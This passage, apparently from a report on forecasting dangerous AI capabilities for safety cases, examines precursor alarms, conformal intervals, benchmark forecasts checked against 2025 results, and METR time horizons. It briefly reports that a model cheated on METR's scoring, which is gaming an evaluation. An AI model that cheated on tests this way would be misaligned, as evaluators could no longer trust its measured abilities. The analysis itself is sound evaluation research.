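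Coverage is also an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Intervals that are always right for A and always wrong for B have 90% coverage. That coverage would not protect a developer whose new model resembles group B.

### What ten correct intervals out of ten prove

The intervals contained the result in all 15 runs that Howe had held back from calibration. That test is weaker than it looks because the held-back runs may have influenced the rule. Howe states that the first experiment was not blind, and 975 steps is the median lead for all thirty runs. Howe then committed to the rule in a public code repository and ran it once on new models. The intervals contained the result for all ten models that were wider and trained on less repetitive text, and for nine of the ten that learned a different artificial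 language.

The formula for a run of failures also works for a run of correct intervals. If all n intervals are correct, the lowest true coverage consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n), which is 74% for ten out of ten. The table gives this lower bound for each of Howe's tests, including a later test of a revised rule.

| Test | Intervals that contained the result | Lowest coverage compatible with the record |
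|---|---|---|
| Same settings, runs held back from calibration | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | 55% |

A forecaster needs 29 correct intervals in a row to show that coverage is at least 90%. Pooling the two tests of ten gives 19 correct out of 20 and a lower limit of 78% on coverage. Howe's record is therefore consistent with the claimed 90% coverage, but also with 80%.

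### When the training settings changed

Howe next changed the training settings to find out why the 975-step gap between the alarm and the ability had been so stable. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. At either setting, the ability would typically appear more than 2,200 steps after the alarm, far outside the predicted 825 to 1,125. Howe concludes that the earlier blind tests succeeded because their changes happened not to affect how long the ability took to emerge.

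Across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm went off at a steadier fraction of the step at which the ability arrived, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, which predicts that the ability will arrive at about 1.19 times the alarm step, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times. In five new runs at an untried learning rate, the ratio was between 1.16 and 1.23.

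The more robust rule is much less precise. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the old interval is 300 steps wide and the new one is 1,375. The new limits also cover nearly the whole range that Howe had seen in the 80 runs.

For a safety argument, the lower limit matters more than the central forecast. If there has been no alarm by step T, the ratio rule implies that the ability will not arrive before step 1.11T, so the developer needs to check again before the run has grown by 11%. This margin holds only if the alarm never misses. In the first three experiments, the alarm came before the ability in all 50 runs, but a miss rate of up to 5.8% is still possible, even if the three sets of runs are similar enough to pool.

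### False alarms

The precursor alarm did not go off in any of the first fifteen control runs. In the ten without repetition, the score never rose above 0.061. Howe had expected the score to rise in those ten runs and cause false alarms, but in such a simple language a previous-token head did not help a model unless the text repeated itself.

Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one, so that a previous-token head is useful by itself. The alarm went off in all ten control runs, although none of those models could gain the ability. Howe fixed this by requiring two signals at the same evaluation, the previous-token score and an early rise in copying. The combined alarm never went off in the ten control runs. In ten runs that did gain the ability, it gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice and ranked the runs perfectly.

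An alarm that always sounds is useless to a developer, even though false alarms do not make a model more dangerous. Howe counts no false alarms in 33 control runs with the right version of the alarm and calls the rate "certified", but zero out of 33 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.7%. A developer would need 59 clean control runs to show that the rate is below 5%, the cap Howe set when choosing between forecasting rules.

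The preprint also reports experiments on grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. One signal at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training. Another forecaster combined several signals to keep false alarms low, but it gave no advance warning when the training method changed. A developer who changes the training recipe with every new model would face the same problem.

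### Why one training run is weak evidence

Under the most widely used definition, discussed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that size only changes the probability that a model has the ability, although the definition suggests that the ability switches on at a particular size.

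They trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common score jumped when the successful group became the larger one. No model succeeded below a certain size, which was well below the size at which most models did.

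They found similar groups in a pretrained language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, 80 times with different seeds, and trained each copy on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing, because they had learned to answer in the required format. Above 20%, all 80 copies reached roughly 25%. These were partly reset models rather than full training runs, and much of the difference in scores came from the answer format.

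Zhao and colleagues tested whether pass-or-fail scoring creates the two groups by using continuous measures of error, and still found them. But the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so a developer could not tell from it which group a model would join.

If a developer bases an inability argument on one trained model that lacks a skill, the evidence is one failure in one training run. The same formula then gives an upper bound of 95%, so up to 95% of models trained in the same way might have the skill. Three hundred failed test runs on the finished model reduce the uncertainty about that model, but not about others trained in the same way. In a lay summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the researchers warn against relying on a single model to show what models of a given size can do. The differences between seeds are largest near the size at which the skill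 appears, which is also where a safety margin is thinnest.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern during training. They examined ten training runs of Pythia, a family of public research models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the small models never succeeded at continuing a repeated sequence, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model.

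They also tested whether the attention heads cause the jump. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, the earlier version gained most of the missing performance. This supports Howe's idea of watching the heads, but the evidence covers only simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Sampling until a success appears

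A tester doesn't need an internal precursor if a model that seems to fail actually succeeds once in 50,000 attempts, because the tester can measure that rate directly. Hu, Liu and colleagues proposed a method for this, called PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). The tester samples answers until r of them pass, where r is usually one or two, and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples. Hu and colleagues stopped at 100,000 samples if nothing had passed. An estimate from a single success is rough, so if the first success comes on the 20,000th sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 790,000 to 1 in 5,400. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise.

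They then looked for a curve that would link the success rate to the size of the model. Training loss is known to fall smoothly as models grow, and from this they derived

−ln p = c·N^(−α),

where p is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to the data. Jones and colleagues used the same type of curve for the riskiest query, with the number of queries in place of N.

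Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one ten times larger succeeds once in 1,000. If p is the success rate, −ln p has fallen by 40%. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in size, the next two models succeed 1.6% and 8.3% of the time. A test with 100 runs would probably show no successes for the first two models and then a sudden first success for the third, although the underlying curve is smooth.

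Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the models up to 1.5 billion to predict how the largest would perform. They tried fitting one curve per test and also one curve per question, with the per-question curves also using the model's loss on the correct answer.

| Test | Measured at 2.4 billion | One curve per question | One curve per test |
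|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, series 1 | 5.99% | 5.99% | 6.55% |
| Writing code, series 2 | 4.28% | 4.40% | 5.19% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

The paper's abstract highlights the prediction for the first row, which was off by 0.05%. The same method's emoji prediction was 19% too high. All of these are still good forecasts of rates that an ordinary test would record as close to zero. But Hu and colleagues gave no intervals, and the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

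The curve also failed on some tasks. On five of eight tests of learning unusual patterns from examples, the success rate grew increasingly faster than the curve, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes produced no successes in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues suspect that several internal mechanisms can solve such a task and that a stronger one takes over as the model grows. They warn that this kind of growth is hard to predict from early results.

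For tasks with several steps, they proved the opposite. If the success rate on each step follows the curve, the success rate on the whole task rises more slowly than the curve, because the hardest step eventually limits it. A forecast would then overstate the danger, which is the safer error. The proof does not apply if the success rate on one of the steps accelerates.

PassUntil is practical when an answer takes a second and a program can check it, which rules out most long agent tasks.

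### What a frontier model would require

Howe lists "frontier applicability" among the things the work has not established, for four reasons. Most of the abilities that worry people have no known precursor. A frontier developer has one run of each kind and no control runs in which the ability cannot form. Changes in the training recipe can break the calibration. Nobody knows why the alarm comes at about 84% of the way, or whether that fraction depends on the model or the ability. The evidence covers one ability, in small models and mostly in artificial languages, and Howe registered the predictions in the project's own repository instead of with a third party.

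The lack of a known precursor seems the hardest of these problems to fix. Induction heads are among the best-understood parts of language models, yet the simple alarm failed completely once the previous-token head had another use. A cyberattack needs many skills, and an alarm inside the model during training would not detect gains from later scaffolding.

The conformal formula needs at least 9 calibration runs for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. No developer will train a frontier model 99 times to calibrate an alarm, because it would cost too much. With fewer runs than these minimums, k exceeds n, and only an infinite interval keeps the guarantee.

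Developers could calibrate on small models and apply the result to a large one, but they would have to show that the errors are exchangeable across sizes. In all three families of public models that Howe checked, the precursor came before the ability. This supports the order of events but is weak evidence about the timing, since Howe had one run for each configuration. The ten Pythia runs per size that Baherwani and colleagues used could support a better test, but for most of training the saved versions are 1,000 steps apart, too far to check an interval 300 steps wide.

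Calibrating on a developer's earlier frontier models has a different weakness. Each was trained using a new recipe and usually more compute, so the order of their forecast errors matters. If progress speeds up, the newest model will tend to beat its forecast by more than the earlier models did, and an interval built from their errors will be too narrow on the side that matters for safety.

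## A 2025 forecast of cyber and coding scores, compared with the results

Outsiders rarely know a frontier model's recipe or how much compute it needed, but they know its release date and scores. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used this public information to forecast the best models' scores on three agent benchmarks in January 2026, a date that has now passed. This was easier than forecasting a first success, because the leading models already scored well above zero on all three.

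SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported bugs in public Python projects for an agent to fix. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and the human experts' result gets 1.

### From release date to score in two steps

Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena from its release date. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. They fitted the line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten.

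The second step is an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·rating + b))).

The parameter a sets how steep the curve is, and a and b together set where it rises. On the log-odds scale, the curve is the straight line a·rating + b. Because the forecast rating also rises in a straight line over time, the forecast log-odds of success grow by the same amount every month. For RE-Bench, where agents can beat the experts, the researchers raised the top of the curve from 1 to 1.67.

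The S-curve came from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that one weighted average of ordinary test scores explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 public models, and that scores on harder tasks were S-shaped functions of a few such averages.

Before making the forecast, Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on past data. They fitted each method to models released before a cutoff date, predicted the scores of newer models on six standard tests, and repeated this with a later cutoff. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting the Arena rating first, and the score from that, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using a weighted average like Ruan's in place of the Arena rating reduced it to 8.2. They chose the Arena rating because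 almost every frontier model has one, while the average requires scores on a whole set of tests.

The forecast had two versions, to account for elicitation. The weak version used the forecasters' own simple agent, which had a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and at most 50 messages per task. The strong version added the best results from public leaderboards. With the simple agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public software built around the same model solved 62.2%. That is a 3.3-fold increase in the odds of success with no change to the model, close to the tripling assumed for illustration in the earlier margin calculation.

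### The scores at the start of 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* collected the best scores at the end of 2025 to grade a survey in which 421 people had forecast the same benchmarks. The table compares both forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Curve, weak elicitation | Curve, strong elicitation | Median of the survey | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
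| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The strong forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the result was 0.40 above the only forecast, or 24% of the curve's full height. The three errors have a root mean square of 17 points, nearly twice the 9.5 from the past data. Three scores are too few to show that the method got worse, but the tests on past data covered much shorter periods, some of only two months.

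The survey did no better on the coding and cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents thought developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The curve's low forecast for Cybench probably has a different cause. The strong forecast for Cybench was only 11 points above the weak one, compared with 33 points for SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues attributed this small gap to how little effort had gone into eliciting Cybench performance. They also warned that nearly all their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs, whereas OpenAI's o1 had just shown that models could also improve by reasoning for longer. They expected that longer reasoning could make progress faster than forecast, as happened on two of the three benchmarks.

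The weak forecasts are harder to grade because they describe one simple agent, while the published scores come from developers who built their own agents. A company's score above 54% on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't show that the weak forecast was wrong.

### Differences in the test conditions

Anthropic reported both the 80.9% and the 82% in its system card (the safety and performance report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.5. The SWE-bench Verified figure is an average over five trials. The leaderboard entries behind the strong forecast used many different agents, and some of the best agents retry a problem before submitting an answer. A like-for-like comparison might have reduced the 6-point error, though by how much is unknown.

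The Cybench figure is also the average success rate of single attempts, but Anthropic left out one of the 40 tasks. When Anthropic later used a set of 35 tasks, the same model scored 89%. An average of 82% on 39 tasks is about 32 solved, and 89% on 35 is about 31, so the model probably failed most of the missing tasks.

The number of attempts could distort a comparison much more. For its own private hacking challenges, Anthropic counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would solve such a task 79% of the time. Comparing a 30-attempt score with a forecast of single-attempt scores would therefore give a false impression of a huge jump in ability.

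SWE-bench Verified has a more basic fault, which is that some of its tests reject correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% may be close to the most that a fair attempt can reach. But Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems, or 435, so models must have passed at least 17 of the flawed ones. Some probably happened to give the exact form of answer that the tests required. Others may have seen the answers in training, since OpenAI also found that frontier models had been exposed to some of the problems.

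The S-curve's ceiling of 100% for this benchmark now looks too high. Other forecasts were also too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted 85% for mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The Cybench forecast is more worrying for a safety argument because it was too low.

### How the dates turned out

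Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach certain scores, and gave 95% intervals for the dates.

| Target | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench, strong elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Score of 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

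On RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro had scored above 1 by the end of 2025, a year ahead of the central forecast. That date falls within the forecast's interval, but the interval is nearly eight years wide. The score also covers only five of the seven problems.

A model probably reached the 90% target on Cybench before the forecast interval began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is dated February 2026, two months before the start of the interval, and Anthropic later reported that the model scored 100% on 35 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, with 30 trials of each. If the model would have failed all five remaining tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 87.5%, but solving even one would bring it to 90%. It is much more likely that it would have solved at least one, since its weaker predecessor seems to have done so.

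All the forecast distributions had a longer tail towards late dates. The Cybench interval runs from 8 months before the central date to 28 months after it. The early end is the one that matters for a safety argument, as it was with Howe's alarm.

### Why the curve gives so little information near zero

An S-curve approaches zero but never reaches it. If every model so far has scored zero on a dangerous task, then for any slope a, lowering b always moves the curve's predictions closer to zero and improves the fit. The fit therefore has no best answer, and the numbers a program returns depend on where it stopped searching.

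After 300 failed runs, the success rate of today's model is probably below 1%. This limits how high the curve can be today but doesn't determine its position or slope. One possible slope comes from Cybench, where the best published score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025. That is an 8.5-fold increase in the odds of success, or nearly threefold every six months. The table combines that rate, and a much slower one, with two success rates for today's model that 300 failures cannot rule out.

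| True success rate today | Growth in odds per year | Time until the rate reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.5-fold | 1.4 years |
| 0.5% | 2-fold | 4.5 years |
| 0.0001% | 8.5-fold | 5.4 years |
| 0.0001% | 2-fold | 17 years |

If the earlier models failed too, all four rows are consistent with the record. A more precise trend line for Arena rating by release date wouldn't help, because it shows how fast ratings rise, not what rating the task requires.

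The data behind the 2025 forecast gave little information about this region. Pimpale and colleagues gave no Arena rating for the three of their 17 models that scored zero on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench or both. The second step needs a rating, so the curves are based only on models that had already solved at least one task. Ten of the 16 models with a Cybench score had solved at most two of the 40 tasks, and one lucky success would raise such a model's score by 2.5 percentage points.

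The typical error on past data, 8 to 10 points, is larger than the whole range of success rates in which first successes happen. If the method forecasts a success rate of 3%, an error of that size means the agent might never succeed or might succeed in one run out of eight. This hardly matters for a benchmark in the middle of its range, but it makes the forecast useless to a developer with a tolerance of 1%.

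Even the 8 to 10 points come mostly from tests on which models don't score zero. On one of the six tests, a set of science questions called GPQA, the weakest model on the list still got 23%. The exception is a set of hard mathematics problems on which several models scored close to zero, but those scores look unreliable. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest Arena rating on the list and solved 1% of the problems, while the older and lower-rated Qwen2-72B solved 38%. The 1% score is more likely due to a fault in the answer format or the grading than to a loss of ability.

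Ruan and colleagues report more optimistically that some supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve, and that they could predict these abilities using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. This worked mainly because they had dozens of public models, which gave them many points along the part of the curve where scores start to rise. If no model anywhere has completed the dangerous task, a developer has no such points.

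### Total scores and single tasks

Forecasting a total score is easier than forecasting when a model will solve a particular task. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen found in 2024 that training compute could predict the combined score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks.

Suppose an agent solves 8 of 40 tasks, and a forecaster correctly predicts that its successor will solve 32. If the successor still solves the original 8, it will also solve 24 of the 32 tasks the first agent failed, but the forecast doesn't identify which ones. Each of those 32 tasks has a 75% chance of being solved if they are equally hard, but if their difficulty varies, the chance for any one of them could be almost anything. In a total score, tasks solved earlier than expected offset tasks solved later than expected, but an inability argument may depend on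 a single task, where an error can't be offset.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 records such an event. For the first time, a Claude model solved, without help, one of Anthropic's private challenges that require an agent to break into several connected machines. Anthropic said the increase in cyber scores was within expectation for a model with better coding and reasoning. That is plausible for the general trend, but a curve through average scores could not have been used to predict when this one success would happen.

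### Bootstrap intervals and the next model

Pimpale and colleagues computed their intervals by bootstrapping. They drew a new data set of the same size at random from the original models, so some models appeared more than once and others not at all. They then refit the line and the curve and recorded the date when the forecast reached the target. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the dates as the interval.

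This method shows how much the forecast depends on which models are in the data. It leaves out the new model's scatter around the curve, which is the extra 1 under the root in the straight-line formula given earlier. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) explains that a bootstrap interval therefore shrinks as data accumulate, even when the curve's formula is wrong in a way that more data cannot fix.

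Their experiments include an example, although they use it for another purpose. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and fitted the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of data. When they extrapolated it to the runs that used the most compute, the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.331, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the loss. They also refitted the formula to 200 bootstrap samples. The refits agreed almost perfectly with one another, and 95% of them had errors between 0.328 and 0.334.

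Bryant and Liu instead use conformal prediction, which builds the interval from past forecast errors, as Howe did for the small transformers. Those errors have to come from the same kind of forecast as the new one. If a forecaster holds back runs at random, most of them lie between the runs used for fitting, so the errors measure how well the formula predicts within the range of the data. A forecast for a bigger model goes beyond that range, where errors are usually larger.

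They therefore sort the runs along the direction of the forecast, for example from least to most compute. They fit the formula to the lowest 40%, predict the runs above that point and record the errors. Then they move the dividing point up by 5 percentage points and repeat, until it passes 85%. A 90% interval cuts off the most extreme 5% of errors on each side. Because the two cutoffs are set separately, the interval can be wider on the side where the formula tends to miss.

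For a forecast over time, the equivalent is to sort the models by release date. Pimpale and colleagues did this in their comparison of methods, but they didn't use the resulting errors to build their intervals. A crude interval would extend two typical errors, or 19 points, on either side of the forecast. For Cybench this gives 47% to 85%, which contains the actual 82%, and the range for SWE-bench Verified also contains the actual 80.9%. For RE-Bench it gives 0.41 to 1.05, which is still too low. The past errors came from forecasts over shorter periods, and uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) illustrates this with a 90% band that widens steadily beyond the data, even though the band assumes the formula is correct.

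Bryant and Liu's procedure cannot guarantee 90% coverage, because the same runs enter its error list several times and the largest past jump may be smaller than the one the forecaster wants to make. They tested it only on loss, which falls smoothly, and state that scores on tasks and emergent abilities are outside its scope.

The procedure would fail if every past model had scored zero. Any sensible method would have forecast scores close to zero, so the recorded errors would be tiny and the interval for the next model would be a narrow band around zero. Such intervals would cover the scores reliably until a model first succeeded. A forecaster can only avoid this by measuring something that changes while the score stays at zero, such as the length of task that models can complete.

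## METR's time horizons and the growth a margin must absorb

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, estimates the time horizons of AI agents. It times skilled people on a set of computer tasks, then estimates how long a task can take them before an agent fails it half the time. An agent's time horizon can double while the agent still scores zero on one dangerous task, so a developer can use time horizons to estimate the part of a safety margin that allows for capability growth.

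### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and some take eight hours or more. Picking the shell script out of four file names, for example, takes three seconds. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times that successful people needed, or an expert's estimate where METR has no usable times. Each agent tries each task about eight times, and METR fits

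log(p/(1−p)) = β·(log h − log t),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For longer tasks, the log-odds fall in a straight line against the logarithm of length. Pimpale and colleagues used the same S-curve with a model's Arena rating in place of task length.

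METR fits each agent's horizon without using its release date. It then plots the horizons by date and fits a line to their logarithms. The slope of that line determines the doubling time.

### How fast horizons have doubled

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. On these tasks, the doubling time was about 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. METR (2026) reported 109 days since 2024 on the old tasks, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by almost a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It published the 89-day estimate before correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure in March 2026.

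Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Liu, Gala and colleagues estimated about six months in *BRIDGE* (2026), using a different method. They inferred each task's difficulty from which models passed it, and used METR's timed tasks only to convert difficulty into human hours. The plausible range for recent years is therefore roughly three to six and a half months, about a factor of two.

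### From doublings to extra test runs

A longer horizon matters to a safety case only if it raises the odds of success on the dangerous task, and the size of that increase depends on how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon on METR's original tasks of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the longer length and 4 to 1 at the shorter. The longer length is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings, so each doubling of length divides the odds by 4^(1/3.42), or 1.5.

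If a successor has twice the horizon and an equally steep curve, the whole curve moves one doubling to the right, and the odds of success on every task rise 1.5-fold. In six months, the horizon doubles 0.93 times at the pace since 2019 and 2.06 times at the pace since 2024, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 or 2.3, respectively.

The 299 failed runs calculated earlier show only that an agent's success rate is below 1% today. To stay below 1% after the odds of success grow 2.3-fold, the rate must be below 0.44% today, which takes about 684 failed runs to show. With 1.5-fold growth, it takes about 435.

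Opus 4.5's success curve on the original tasks was unusually shallow. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the odds of success change by a factor of 1.7 to 2 with each doubling of task length. On the newer tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 50% horizon had barely moved, but the gap was now sixfold, which gives a factor of 1.7. The table gives the growth in odds over six months and the approximate number of failed runs needed to show a success rate below 1% throughout that period.

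| Doubling time of the horizon | Odds change 1.5-fold per doubling | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.5-fold growth, 435 runs | 1.6-fold, 491 runs | 1.9-fold, 568 runs |
| 4 months | 1.8-fold, 547 runs | 2.2-fold, 665 runs | 2.8-fold, 841 runs |
| 89 days | 2.3-fold, 684 runs | 3.0-fold, 895 runs | 4.2-fold, 1,235 runs |

These totals have no stated confidence level because the growth is a best guess, and they don't account for better elicitation. The extra testing still looks modest. If the conversion is right, a tester would need at most about four times as many runs to allow for six months of progress.

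### A check against OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help, so it can be used to check the growth factors on work that METR did not design. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold respectively in those seven months, or about 2.5-fold and 3.0-fold in six. Both six-month figures are above the range implied by Opus 4.5's shallow curve and inside the range of the table. Growth at these rates would require about 730 to 890 failed runs.

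The steepness also fits. The odds of success on the shorter tasks were 2.0 times those on the longer ones in March and 1.6 times in October. But OpenAI's tasks are whatever its staff assigned. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving systems, so a shift towards easier work would look like growth in ability.

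Naam is much more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses company data to put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates made by converting a general capability index into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

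Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read a METR horizon as the length of a job that a company can hand over to a model. It is less reassuring for a safety margin, because an inability argument depends on the model failing long tasks. The odds of success on OpenAI's tasks rose fastest where success was rarest, which flattened the curve, and a flattening curve can leave the 80% horizon almost unchanged while success on long tasks climbs. A straight line through OpenAI's two October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. That matches Naam's number, though he had adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the exact match is partly luck.

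### Measurement error beside growth

For the newest models, the uncertainty about the current time horizon is larger than six months of growth. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it added in May 2026, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert. That range spans 2.7 doublings, or eight months of progress at the fast pace and seventeen at the slow one. The odds at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 3 if each doubling multiplies the odds by 1.5, and by a factor of 6.5 if it multiplies them by 2.

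The intervals are wide because METR has too few hard tasks. To bracket an agent's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it cannot. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to limit its horizon from above. Its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

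Scoring decisions can matter more than sampling noise. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated a horizon of anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. That range spans at least 4.6 doublings, and additional runs would not narrow it. METR normally has software and human reviewers look for such attempts and rescore them. A cheated pass is not useful evidence of general skill, but it is harder to dismiss in a cyber evaluation, because an agent that breaks the scoring program may have shown some of the skill that the tester is worried about.

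Kwa and colleagues trust their estimate of the doubling time more than their estimate of any single model's horizon, because errors are highly correlated between models. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for its length raises every model's horizon, which moves the whole trend line up but leaves its slope almost unchanged. This helps a developer who uses only the doubling time and measures the dangerous task separately. If the danger line is itself a time horizon, the developer has to allow for the full 2.7 doublings.

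METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less and that it had to build much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. The full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended work, and found that progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

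Progress on judgement was weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year and would not have shown this improvement. The graded ratings do show it, but they give no growth rate that a developer could build into a margin.

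### What an average curve hides about one task

METR's tasks take people up to about 30 hours. On the curve fitted to the original tasks, Opus 4.5 would succeed on 26% of 30-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate falls to 1% at 11.3 doublings beyond its 50% horizon, or about 12,000 hours, which is six years of a person's work. On the steeper curve fitted to the newer tasks, it reaches 1% at about 1,900 hours, or eleven months. The two curves give nearly the same 50% horizon, but they differ almost sevenfold in the task length at which success falls to 1%, the rate that matters for a safety argument.

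METR does not publish horizons for 99% success. It explains that measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Kwa and colleagues said they could not measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. Measuring a horizon near 1% success would require tasks long enough that a modern agent nearly always fails, and METR hasn't had them.

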